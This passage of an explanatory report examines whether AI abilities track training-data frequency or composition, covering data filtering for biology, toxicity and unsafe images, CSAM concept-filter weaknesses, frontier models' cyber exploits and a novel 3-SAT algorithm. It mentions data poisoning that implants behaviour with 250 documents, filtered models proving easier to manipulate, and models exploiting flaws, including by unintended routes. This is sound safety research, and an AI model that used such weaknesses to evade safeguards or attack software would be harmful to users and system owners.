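The evidence on whether larger models relearn filtered knowledge more easily is also mixed. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less further training, as a proportion of their pretraining, to catch up with unfiltered ones, but Roland and colleagues found that larger models recovered less of the gap when trained further on virology. The two measures can disagree because a smaller proportion of a much larger pretraining run may still be more text.

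Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* suggests that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. A filter broad enough to remove such an ability would also remove much of what made the model useful.

### Why toxic text is different

Filtering *toxic* text, such as insults and hate speech, has had less encouraging results. According to Rathi and Radford, many studies have found that this filtering makes models less toxic. But models that have seen less toxic text are worse at recognizing it, which causes problems when developers later try to teach them how to respond to toxic requests.

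O'Brien and colleagues describe two 2025 studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and coauthors, that found this kind of backfire. In both, models pretrained on filtered text and then given safety training were sometimes easier to manipulate than models pretrained on unfiltered text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues propose combining filtering with rewriting unsafe web text in a safer context and adding examples of refusals to the pretraining data. When O'Brien and colleagues tested models from that project, the filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful further training better than unfiltered ones.

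Both earlier teams suggested that a model has to understand harmful behavior to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this is true only of *propensities*, tendencies such as being rude or going along with a harmful request, which require no precise knowledge. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data, so they expect filtering to work for it.

Rathi and Radford's refusal experiment partly tests whether a model must understand a subject to refuse to discuss it. They trained their filtered models to decline medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model that had never seen medical tokens declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. It should have done worst if refusal always required understanding, so the result fits the distinction between knowledge and propensity.

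But the document-filtered model also lacked medical knowledge, and it declined ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The distinction doesn't explain why it did worse. Rathi and Radford suggest a simpler explanation for the successful case, that the model learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Consistent with this, filtered models could tell medical text from other text but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. Document filtering leaves some medical words in the data, which may have made unfamiliarity a less reliable signal. Toxic sentences consist mostly of words the model has seen many times in harmless contexts, so unfamiliarity is little help in recognizing them.

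Filtering may work better for biology than for insults because biology is knowledge, or because its components are rare outside the documents that the filter deletes. The existing comparison can't separate these explanations, because hazardous biology has both features and toxic text has neither. The studies also measured different outcomes. The biology experiments tested what a model knew, while the toxicity experiments tested how well its safety training held up, and a model can become harder to train safely without becoming better at writing insults.

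A better test would use an ability that requires precise knowledge but has common components, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. O'Brien and colleagues' explanation suggests that filtering should work for this ability. If the rarity of the components matters instead, filtering might remove the names and details of known flaws but leave much of the ability to find new ones, which depends on ordinary programming skills. Roland and colleagues removed four subjects, including cybersecurity, from models with 800 million parameters. Filtering worked well on average, but they averaged the results over several combinations of subjects and measured how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could find flaws. O'Brien has written that removing offensive cybersecurity knowledge without harming ordinary software engineering is plausibly difficult, but had expected the same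 of biology.

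## Removing unsafe images from training data

Filtering is harder for unsafe images than for hazardous biology because the components of unsafe images are so common. A developer can delete every violent image from a dataset, but people and kitchen knives will still appear in the remaining images.

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of a 1.2-billion-parameter image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe pictures. Most of the datasets contained about 8 million computer-generated pictures with captions. LlavaGuard, an automated classifier, flagged 96,000 of the original pictures (1.2%) as unsafe. Its nine categories include nudity, violence, weapons and disasters. The researchers removed all the flagged pictures from one model's dataset and raised their share to 5% and 9.6% in others by adding copies. They then gave each model 10,000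 prompts, 9,000 of them intended to produce unsafe pictures, and used LlavaGuard to judge the results.

| Training pictures | Unsafe share | Unsafe count | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| About 8 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| About 8 million | 5% | 412,000, with copies | 25.5% |
| About 9 million | 9.6% | 829,000, with copies | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
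| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |

Unsafe outputs rose with the unsafe share and then leveled off. If p is the share in percent, the researchers' fitted curve for the percentage of unsafe outputs is

16.6 + 10.6 × p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16).

The curve approaches a ceiling of about 27% and reaches half of its total rise at a share of 1.2%. It has four adjustable numbers and the experiment tested only four shares, so the close fit is weak evidence for the curve. But the measurements alone show that removing the last few unsafe pictures matters most. Cutting the share from 9.6% to 5% lowered unsafe outputs by less than one percentage point, while cutting it from 1.2% to zero lowered them by four points.

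The effect appeared only with prompts meant to produce unsafe pictures. On the 1,000 ordinary prompts, every model's unsafe rate was between 0.5% and 1.5%, with no trend. An evaluator who tested only ordinary prompts would have concluded that the unsafe training pictures made no difference.

Friedrich and colleagues describe the increase from 1.2% unsafe images in the training data to 20.6% in the outputs as a 17-fold amplification. This is misleading, because 90% of the prompts were meant to elicit unsafe images, and 16.6% of the outputs were unsafe even when the model was trained without any unsafe images.

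### Share, count and exposure

Two comparisons in the table separate the effect of the share of unsafe pictures from the effect of their count. Increasing the count from 12,100 to 96,000 while holding the share at 1.2% made no significant difference to unsafe outputs. Keeping the same 96,000 unsafe pictures but raising their share from 1.2% to 9.6% increased unsafe outputs from 20.6% to 26.2%. The count of unsafe pictures would therefore have been a poor basis for a forecast.

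Share and exposure are harder to separate because each model trained on the same number of pictures, about 25.6 million including repeats. A share of 1.2% therefore meant an exposure of about 310,000 unsafe pictures, and a share of 9.6% meant about 2.5 million, whatever the size of the dataset. Either the higher share or the higher exposure could explain the difference in outputs.

To separate the effect of share from that of exposure, the researchers trained another model with a 0.6% share of unsafe pictures for twice as long. Doubling the exposure raised the unsafe rate only from 18.4% to 18.8%. This model had seen about as many unsafe pictures as the models with a 1.2% share, which scored 20.0% and 19.7% in two runs on the same prompts. The gap of about one point suggests that share predicts the unsafe rate better than exposure does, but each rate has a standard error of about 0.6 points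 and the researchers ran the longer training only once. The evidence against forecasting from exposure is therefore much weaker than the evidence against forecasting from the count of unsafe pictures.

The share of unsafe images doesn't determine the unsafe rate by itself either. The model with the smallest dataset, 100,000 pictures, was trained on each picture about 256 times. It produced less varied pictures and had a higher unsafe rate than the other models with a 1.2% share.

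These results do not necessarily conflict with the finding by Souly and colleagues that a nearly constant number of documents is enough to implant a behavior in language models of different sizes. Souly and colleagues measured whether a model learned one simple behavior at all, while Friedrich and colleagues measured how often a model produced many kinds of picture. For a developer with a fixed training budget, the image results suggest limiting the share of unsafe pictures left after filtering.

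### Categories that did not follow frequency

The unsafe pictures in the original dataset added four points to the unsafe rate. Weapons made up 37.5% of these pictures but accounted for only 0.8 points of the increase, while nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that a category's share of the unsafe data does not predict its effect.

Their figures support a weaker conclusion, that frequency predicted the rough order of the effects but not their sizes. The four most common categories (weapons, nudity, violence and sexual content) also had the four largest increases, and the rank correlation across all nine categories is about 0.7.

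The researchers suggest that training examples matter most when a category requires specific visual knowledge, such as what a naked body looks like, and less when it depends on context, such as whether a scene is humiliating. Most of the results fit this explanation. Across the seven models, outputs with nudity and sexual content closely followed the unsafe share, while outputs with hate and self-harm did not. Weapons are an exception, because a rifle also has a specific appearance, but weapons outputs followed the unsafe share less closely. This may be because pictures the filter classified as safe already contained many knives, tools and toy guns. Even the model with no flagged training pictures produced outputs in the weapons category 2.9% of the time.

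Repeating a few pictures also had a limited effect. The original dataset had about 200 self-harm pictures. For the 9.6% model, the researchers added about 80,000 copies to each category, which made the model's exposure to self-harm roughly 400 times as high. Self-harm rose from 0.2% to 0.6% of outputs. The increase may have been small because the copies added no variety.

### Where the remaining unsafe pictures come from

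When prompted for unsafe images, the model trained without any flagged images still produced them 18.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for the model trained on the original dataset. Filtering therefore reduced the rate by about a fifth. The researchers report a reduction of about 35%, but they compare the filtered model with one trained on data in which they had artificially raised the share of unsafe images to 5%.

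They call the remaining 16.6% in the full test a floor and attribute much of it to the generator's ability to compose unsafe pictures from safe ones. They reached this conclusion mainly by ruling out other explanations, so it depends on how well their controls excluded them.

LlavaGuard could have missed some unsafe training pictures. To test this, the researchers trained a new model only on pictures that four different classifiers all considered safe. This removed another 14.7% of the supposedly safe dataset, but the floor fell only to 13.6%. They also argue that missed pictures were too few to matter, since a majority of the other three classifiers flagged only 1.0% of the original "0%" dataset. That argument is weak because, according to their own curve, a 1.0% share adds nearly five points, which is more than the stricter filter lowered the floor. Missed pictures could therefore explain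 part of the original floor, but they are less likely to explain the remaining 13.6%, unless all four classifiers have the same blind spots.

The size of the reduction is uncertain too. When the researchers trained five models on the 0% dataset and tested each with five random seeds, the unsafe rate ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%.

The generator's text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers that the generator can use, may also contribute to the floor. It had learned from other data before the experiment, and filtering the pictures did not change it. Replacing it with CLIP's text encoder lowered the floor to 14.7%, and using SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to suppress unsafe meanings, lowered it to 9.6%. The encoder therefore affects the floor, but SafeCLIP may work by keeping the request from reaching the generator, without reducing the generator's ability to produce unsafe images. Removing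 the average difference between safe and unsafe prompts from the original encoder's output did not lower the unsafe rate, so the encoder's contribution doesn't depend on that difference.

Other pretrained networks also helped to train the generator, including DINOv2, an image-recognition model that had learned from pictures outside the filtered dataset. During the generator's training, these networks processed only the pictures in its dataset, so they couldn't expose it to unsafe ones. They could still have passed on information about which visual features matter. All the models were trained with the same pretrained networks, so none of the comparisons tests this.

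LlavaGuard's broad definition of "unsafe", which includes disasters and substance abuse, could also raise the floor. The researchers had three other classifiers judge the same outputs under different rules. All four classifiers still judged some of the 0% model's outputs unsafe, at rates from 9.2% to 19.3%.

Errors in judging the outputs are the least well controlled explanation. The low rate on ordinary prompts suggests that LlavaGuard seldom flags ordinary pictures by mistake, but a prompt for an unsafe picture may produce a distorted or ambiguous one. A quarter of the way through training, LlavaGuard flagged about a third of the 0% model's outputs in one run, and almost exactly the same fraction of outputs from the models with shares of 0.6% and 1.2%. The rate for the 0% model then fell by half as training continued. A generator is unlikely to lose its ability to combine concepts as it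 learns to draw, so many of the early flags were probably mistakes, and some of the final flags may be mistakes too. All four judges were automated, so having people rate a sample of the final outputs would help to settle this.

The floor also depended more on the attempt than on the prompt. When the researchers tried 256 prompts 16 times each on the 0% model, 57% of the prompts never produced an unsafe picture, 40% sometimes did, and 2% always did. Testing each prompt only once therefore understates how many prompts can produce an unsafe picture.

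Training the 0% model on 1.5 million real photographs instead of synthetic pictures raised the floor to 23.1%, so the floor can arise without unsafe traces left by other image generators. Further training the 0% model on attractive pictures that all four classifiers classified as safe raised its unsafe rate from 16.6% to 25.3%. The researchers suggest that the rate rose because the model had become more capable and realistic, as the composition view would predict. But tripling the generator's size left the floor almost unchanged, at 16.3%.

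Composition probably explains a substantial part of the floor, since controlled experiments show that image generators can combine concepts they have seen only separately. But the 13.6% does not measure composition. A more direct test would remove images of one component concept as well as the unsafe images, then check whether the model can still produce the unsafe combination.

### Keeping two components apart

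The clearest practical reason to remove a component concept from training data is to prevent AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult sexual content may combine the two even if it has never seen abuse material. Developers have to remove abuse material in any case, but if models can combine concepts this way, removing it may not be enough.

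*Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), by the child-protection nonprofit Thorn, asks developers of open-source models to make "best efforts" to keep pictures, video and audio of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. Thorn (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI among the companies that have pledged to adopt its broader child-safety principles. After the first year, Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) warned that removing abuse material "isn't enough" on its own and that more companies needed to address the risk of models combining depictions of children with adult sexual content.

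A developer can separate the components by removing either one. Removing adult sexual content interferes less with legitimate uses of many products, but results from Friedrich and colleagues suggest that doing so completely is difficult. Removing all flagged pictures lowered the share of outputs in the nudity and sexual-content categories from 7.7% to 5.1%, a reduction of only about a third.

In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation by Text-to-Image Models*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested removing images of children from the training data instead, because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct." Removing all pictures of people would be simpler still, but would make the model much less useful. They cite an earlier experiment in which researchers did this and then couldn't get the image generator to produce people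 at all.

Researchers compared more than 20 automated ways to detect children in pictures. The best one found 93.9% of the pictures of children in a labeled sample of photographs and other pictures of people, but it also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children. In a training set of billions of pictures, missing about 6% of those that show children could leave millions of them in the data.

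The researchers then trained image generators on unfiltered and filtered versions of two datasets. In the smaller dataset, with 2.3 million pictures, the filter reduced the share with children from about 7% to 0.6%, leaving at least 9,800 pictures of children. In the larger one, with 34 million pictures of faces, it reduced the share from about 12% to 2%, leaving about 519,000.

For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers used a harmless proxy task, generating a picture of a child wearing glasses, and had people judge the results. Filtering made the picture harder to produce, but success was still very likely within 12 attempts. The children produced by filtered models also looked at least six years older. The researchers concluded that current filters offer limited protection when users can only prompt a model, and none when users can modify it. A separate test with a cartoon character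 indicated that even a perfect filter would not protect a model that users can modify.

These results are good evidence that a model can still use a component after its share of the training data is cut twelvefold. They are weaker evidence about unseen combinations, because some of the children who remained in the data may have been wearing glasses. The proxy is also simpler than the content it stands for. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that a model's abilities may differ between the two, and that their test doesn't cover body poses or pictures without faces. But they expect such filters to work less well on larger datasets, because the same detection rate leaves more pictures of children and larger models generalize better.

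### What the filter cost

The filter removed about 27% of each dataset, including many pictures with no children. Models trained on the filtered face dataset had more trouble drawing playgrounds, probably because most playground pictures in the original dataset showed children. Models trained on either filtered dataset drew mothers who looked older. Those trained on the filtered face dataset also made pictures of women and mothers look more like paintings and less like photographs. A filter with fewer false alarms fixed some of these problems but caused others.

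Standard measures of image quality mostly didn't detect these changes, because they average over many kinds of picture. Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of quality from removing unsafe pictures, but they too relied mainly on averages. Their result is good evidence that filtering doesn't make pictures worse in general, but it does little to rule out that some legitimate subjects, such as medical scenes or paintings with nude figures, became harder to draw.

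### How many examples are too many?

In *Position*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) studied combinations that were absent from the training data. They trained small image generators on portraits of blond people without glasses and people with other hair colors who wore glasses. The models could still generate blond people with glasses. With 4,000 pictures of blond people in the training data, this combination appeared in about 0.1% of outputs when there were 750 pictures of people with glasses, and in 1.5% when there were 1,000.

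This sharp rise resembles the thresholds that Okawa and Lubana found, but the threshold depends on how hard the tester tries to produce the combination. In a second experiment, with black hair, the researchers steered the models toward the combination. It appeared in about 9% of outputs with only 64 pictures of glasses, and in 27% with 250. The change in hair color may account for some of the difference, but an evaluator who counted only combinations that appeared without steering could greatly underestimate what a model can do. It is unknown whether these thresholds rise or fall in much larger generators.

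Kale and colleagues ask whether removing even 99.9% of the relevant pictures would be enough, and whether a model can use two components separately but not together. They also want a reliable way to erase a concept from a trained model. Retraining without the harmful data is the most dependable method, but it can be too expensive. Cheaper methods don't guarantee the concept's removal, and some prompts can still bring it back.

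These questions are unusually hard to answer because in the United States it is illegal to generate child sexual abuse material intentionally, even to test a safeguard. According to the paper, reporting hotlines can hold such material but can't test whether models can produce it. Law enforcement can run those tests but may lack the money or expertise. Most evaluators therefore have to rely on proxy tasks and what they know about the training data.

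Outsiders often know little about the data or the safeguards. The researchers examined public documentation for 14 widely used image and video generators and found that only the documentation for OpenAI's two Sora models had sections on child safety and abuse material. Five systems had no public model documentation. Some of the other developers may have safeguards they haven't described.

### A removable part of the model

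Filtering out a picture also removes its harmless content, such as the lighting and background. In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) instead train an image generator on all the data but try to confine restricted concepts to a part of the model that the developer can later remove. For a picture of a rifle on sand, a language model splits the caption into "an assault rifle" and "a dark object resting on sand." The removable part receives the first description, and a shared part receives the second.

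The method relies on composition to preserve useful abilities. In a small demonstration, the researchers treated the digits 5 to 9 as restricted and included thick strokes only in pictures of those digits. After they removed the restricted part, the model could not draw the restricted digits, but it could draw thick versions of 0 to 4, which were not in its training data.

They then trained models on CC12M, a large collection of web pictures, in which 11 restricted categories covered about 38% of the data. The categories included weapons, children and infants, and some harmless concepts. An automated judge measured how often each model produced a restricted concept on request. The two quality scores measure how well a model follows safe prompts, and higher is better.

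| Training method | Restricted concept produced | DPG-Bench quality score | PRISM-Bench quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 56.4% | 84.2 | 5.59 |
| Restricted pictures removed | 5.9% | 79.3 | 4.79 |
| All data, restricted part removed after training | 13.3% | 82.3 | 5.02 |

The removable part recovered about 60% of the quality lost to filtering on one test and 30% on the other. But the model produced restricted concepts more than twice as often as the filtered model, which may be unacceptable for the most serious harms.

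Even the filtered model had a floor of 5.9%. When the researchers trained models only on ImageNet pictures of dogs and related animals, those models produced other requested objects, such as garbage trucks, at most 2% of the time. The difference may be due to composition, because the pictures left in CC12M shared many components with the restricted ones, while the ImageNet animal pictures contained few of the components needed. It may also be due to restricted pictures that the filter missed, because an automated labeler had to find them in CC12M, while ImageNet's labels made it easy to exclude whole categories.

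If a combination of concepts is harmful, the developer would still have to decide which concept to restrict, because a shared part of the model that learned both might combine them.

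## What frontier models have done beyond their training examples

Experiments with small models can show exactly what was missing from the training data, but not what a much more capable model could do without it. Outsiders can't search the training data of the leading companies' models, but some of these models have produced results that nobody knew before, so those results can't have been in the data.

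### An algorithm that experts thought impossible

The clearest recent example concerns 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic. The task is to determine whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true." Trying every choice of values takes up to 2^n steps, or about 10^30 for 100 variables. Faster methods existed, but the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* held that the exponent must grow in proportion to n for any method.

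Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted this hypothesis. The o(n) in the title stands for an exponent that grows more slowly than n, as √n does. The algorithm also counts the solutions, which is a harder problem. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16, 2026, with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens, or very roughly ten million words. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. Anthropic also formalized the result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. According to Anthropic, OpenAI independently reported a similar result from one of its internal models at about the same time.

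The finished algorithm did not appear in the training data, and much of the related text would have supported the opposite conclusion. Computer scientists had used the hypothesis for years as a starting assumption. The paper cites a well-known result that two texts can't be compared much faster than by the standard method unless a stronger version of the hypothesis is false. McCoy and colleagues found that a model tends to produce likely text when its uncertainty is high, and in this case the likely text was wrong.

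However, many of the surrounding ideas were public. The paper cites 92 works, including research on counting problems, on how much computation multidimensional arrays require, and on octonions, an eight-dimensional number system, but a reference list doesn't show which ideas the model used in its search. Two companies also reported similar results within a short time of each other, which hints that the necessary parts were widely available, although the companies may also have trained their models in similar ways.

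### Two flaws in PHP

PHP is a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. In October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an outsider run code on a server. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. Google's Wiz team independently found both flaws some weeks later, using the same model and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

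This case is weaker evidence than the 3-SAT algorithm because flaws of this kind were already known. According to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), PHP's security team had known about one of the flaws since an audit in 2024. Work on a fix stalled, partly because nobody knew how an attacker could use the flaw to run code. In Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities*, one of the finders recalls a related flaw that the researcher Stefan Esser reported in 2004. Esser considered it too dangerous to publish a working attack, and the two companies that later built attacks kept them private. A model could therefore have learned that this kind of flaw existed, but probably not how to exploit it.

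People also contributed a great deal to the discovery. Calif said it used only generally available models, and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model. The discovery is therefore evidence of what experts and a model can do together. It still matters for forecasting because some attackers are experts too.

### What the finished output's count can't predict

The strict frequency view is wrong about outputs like the 3-SAT algorithm and a working attack on PHP. A forecast based only on how often the finished output appears in the training data would have given the algorithm no chance and the attack almost none.

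These results don't rule out a forecast based on components. PHP's source code is public, programmers have written about similar flaws for decades, and the training data of any leading model probably include much of published mathematics. A more flexible frequency forecaster could count this related material and predict that models would do well both at finding software flaws and at mathematics.

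The composition view also has a problem. Training data covers the components of nearly every open problem in mathematics well, so if common components were enough, models should have solved all of these problems at once. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published in August, described an unreleased Claude model's attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a particular function. The model failed, but it improved a longstanding lower bound on the fraction of zeros that behave as the hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis was proved in November with the help of AI. Published mathematics can't have changed much in three months, so the difference probably lay in the models and in how people used them. Forecasters can use counts of components to judge where success is possible, but they also have to measure how well a particular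 model combines those components.

### Where Mythos's cyber abilities came from

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected partners, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) compared it with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

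Mythos Preview's developers write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the capabilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and note that the same improvements made the model better at fixing flaws. If they are right, a developer can't avoid such capabilities just by leaving cyberattacks out of post-training.

In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, however, Beren (2026), who works on post-training, guesses that Anthropic used reinforcement learning directly on cyberattacks. The main evidence is that Mythos Preview improved much more in cybersecurity than in most other areas, whereas larger pretraining runs usually bring modest gains in all areas. Attacks also suit reinforcement learning because there is plenty of software to practice on and it is much easier to tell whether an attack worked than to create one.

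Anthropic's account deserves more weight, because the company knows how it trained the model and Beren had no inside information. Beren also wrote that Anthropic had never stated where the abilities came from, although Carlini and colleagues had done so four days earlier. But the word "explicitly" doesn't rule out related training. Training a model to find and fix bugs in ordinary programs would exercise many of the same skills, and it is unclear from the statement how much of that Anthropic did.

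An uneven improvement isn't strong evidence of direct training either. An attack needs several steps to succeed, so a model that gets better at a step where earlier models always failed can suddenly complete many attacks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit this explanation. Its test, ExploitBench, divides the work of attacking a browser component into 16 abilities and checks each one automatically. Every model tested could trigger the known flaws. Models before Opus 4.6 got no further, and only Mythos Preview could reliably get past the next major defense. Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 of 41 cases. No other model did so with the same harness (the software around the model), though one did in two cases with a proprietary harness.

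The 41 flaws were already public, so Mythos Preview could have memorized some of the attacks. But in one case, an author of the test had privately discussed the same plan of attack with another expert and dismissed it as too complex. According to that author, Mythos Preview carried it out with no public information on the technique. Cheng and colleagues also tested models on 12 flaws reported after the models' training data ended, all in *smart contracts* (programs that hold and transfer digital money). Each model had eight attempts per flaw, and only Mythos Preview exploited all 12.

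If Beren is right about Mythos, the model may have practiced attacks a huge number of times in post-training, and a forecaster could have predicted the result by counting those attempts. If Anthropic is right, there was no such practice to count, and a forecaster would have had to look at ordinary programming. Even Beren thinks that reinforcement learning started from Claude's existing programming skills. This is consistent with the experiments in which reinforcement learning improved composition only when the model already had sound component skills and could solve some of the composed problems.

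### Why cheap checking matters

Mathematics and software both have abundant training data, and a computer can easily check many of the answers. These checks help developers during training, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. They also help after training, because a user can run a model many times and keep only what works.

Carlini and colleagues' search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, illustrates the second benefit. They ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total. The most serious flaw it found was 27 years old. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

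A search like this is practical only if someone can separate real flaws from false ones. Existing tools do this almost perfectly for errors in how a program uses memory. Anthropic reported 112 flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, and all of them turned out to be real.

Anthropic hired security professionals to review the model's most serious reports of software flaws before sending them to developers. The reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the first 198 reports. Review and repair were so much slower than discovery that developers had fully fixed less than 1% of the potential flaws when Anthropic published its findings.

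In mathematics, Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still need to check that the formal statement says what they intended. The public entry for the 3-SAT paper describes the text as primarily AI-generated and lists the level of human understanding as "some parts." A mechanical check can therefore establish that a model has produced something new and correct before people fully understand it.

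Both fields have plentiful data and outputs that are easy to check, so these successes don't show how much each factor contributed. Forecasters could help separate the two by comparing how models do on tasks with plentiful text but slow or disputed checks, such as writing a business strategy, and on tasks with almost no text but an automatic check, such as solving puzzles in a newly invented programming language. If models did much better on the second kind, forecasters should give more weight to how easily an output can be checked and less to how much related text exists.

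### Laboratory work and whole projects

Models have had less success with tasks that lack a quick automatic check. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly affect whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

This is some of the best evidence that good answers about biology don't necessarily help people in practice, because the researchers measured what people did in the lab. A novice has to carry out the instructions, notice when something goes wrong and describe the problem well enough for the model to help. Written descriptions may also leave out much of what an experienced biologist knows about handling materials, so a count of biology documents could overstate how well the training data cover the necessary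 skills.

But the trial measured the combined performance of a beginner and a model, so it doesn't show what the model could have worked out alone. It also divided 153 people between two groups, so it could easily have missed an improvement of ten percentage points. And the models it tested are well over a year old. The result should reduce a forecaster's estimate of how much those models helped beginners, but it is weak evidence about current models, and weaker still about experts who use them.

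The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent succeeds on a project if its result is judged at least as good as a human professional's. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of the projects at high effort, compared with about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best of these models still failed on more than half of these ordinary commercial projects in the same month that AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

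Projects have many requirements, so errors accumulate as they do in multi-step procedures. If a typical project had ten equally difficult requirements and errors were independent, an agent with a 41.3% success rate would meet each requirement about 92% of the time. The best agent in October 2025 completed only 2.5% of projects, which would correspond to about 69% per requirement. Real projects don't fit these assumptions exactly, so the per-requirement figures are only illustrative.

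Even in cybersecurity, success depends heavily on the target. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to, but not reliably on well-defended ones, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. In ExploitGym, another test that Cheng and colleagues describe, Mythos Preview had two hours to attack each of 898 known flaws, with some security defenses switched off. It succeeded using the intended flaw on 157 tasks, or about 17%, and reached the target by a different route on another 69. Counting only the intended route would miss nearly a third of its successes.

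### Selective reports and secret training

Companies publicize a model's breakthroughs much more readily than its failures. Anthropic's 3-SAT announcement omits how many other famous problems its models tried and failed to solve, so nobody can use it to estimate how often a model will solve such a problem. One genuine success is enough to show that a model can produce an output, but forecasting the next success requires data on failures too. The August report on the Riemann hypothesis is useful partly because it describes a failure, although Anthropic might not have published it if the attempt had produced nothing else.

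Tests with a fixed list of tasks, such as ExploitBench and the *Remote Labor Index*, avoid much of this problem because they count every task. Testimony from outside the companies also helps. Willison (2026) quotes Donald Knuth, a computer scientist who had long been doubtful about generative AI, as saying that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had worked on for several weeks. Knuth had no product to sell, but people are more likely to write about a surprising success than about another failure.

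Developers' claims about security are particularly hard to check, because publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. Carlini and colleagues could describe less than 1% of what they had found. For some of the rest, they published a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from a document and used later to confirm that the document existed at the time and hasn't changed. They promised to release the documents once the flaws were fixed. Releasing them would prove that Anthropic had the findings in April, but wouldn't show how much human help the model had received.

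Secret training data are less of a problem when nobody knew the model's output beforehand. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model can't have found a previously unknown flaw by remembering it from its training data. That is right if the flaw really was unknown, but the PHP case shows that a flaw that seems new may not be. Even when the flaw is new, a forecaster trying to explain the model's success needs to know how often the components and similar combinations appeared in its training data, and only the developer can find that out.

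The largest gap in the public evidence is post-training, because outsiders rarely know which tasks a model practiced, how many times, or how close those tasks were to its later successes. The dispute over Mythos was about these unknowns, and the most direct public evidence is one sentence from Anthropic. To settle such a dispute, a developer could test saved copies of the model from before and after each stage of post-training, and publish the results with a list of the kinds of task used in each stage. A sharp rise in scores during a stage that included no security tasks would support Anthropic's explanation, while a rise only after the model began practicing attacks would support Beren's.

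## Safety evaluations based on data and on component skills

Evaluators can look for signs of a dangerous ability in a model's training data or in its behavior. The data is more useful if the frequency view is right, and tests of behavior are more useful if the composition view is right. However, evaluators can rarely run a whole dangerous task, so they usually have to infer the result from its parts.

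### Auditing the training data

On the frequency view, a safety evaluation starts with an audit of the training data. The evaluator lists hazardous facts and procedures, searches the data for them, and estimates how often each one will appear during training. After training, the evaluator tests whether the model can recall them. If the search finds almost nothing and the model fails the recall test, the evaluator treats the risk as low.

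An audit, like the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance*, takes few resources compared with training. Recall tests are quick to run, but experts have to write the questions.

It is much harder to show that the search missed very little. Suppose a dataset has a billion documents, and the evaluator reads 10,000 random ones that the search did not flag and finds nothing hazardous. If a fraction q of the unflagged documents were hazardous, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − q)^10,000, which is 5% when q is about 0.03%. The sample therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only a total of more than about 300,000 hazardous documents. To rule out more than H hazardous documents among N, the evaluator has to read about

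3N / H

of them. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to implant a simple behavior in a model. Ruling out more than 250 in this dataset would take a sample of 12 million. A language model could read that many, but if it wrongly flagged one harmless document in a thousand, people would have 12,000 false alarms to check.

Even a perfect audit of the training data is good evidence about arbitrary facts but not about abilities that combine common component skills, such as attacking software. An audit can also exaggerate the risk when hazardous material is too rare for a model to learn. The recall test should show that the model hasn't learned the material if the answers are hard to guess, but a model that fails the test may still find the facts with a search engine.

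### Absent data as a condition of safety

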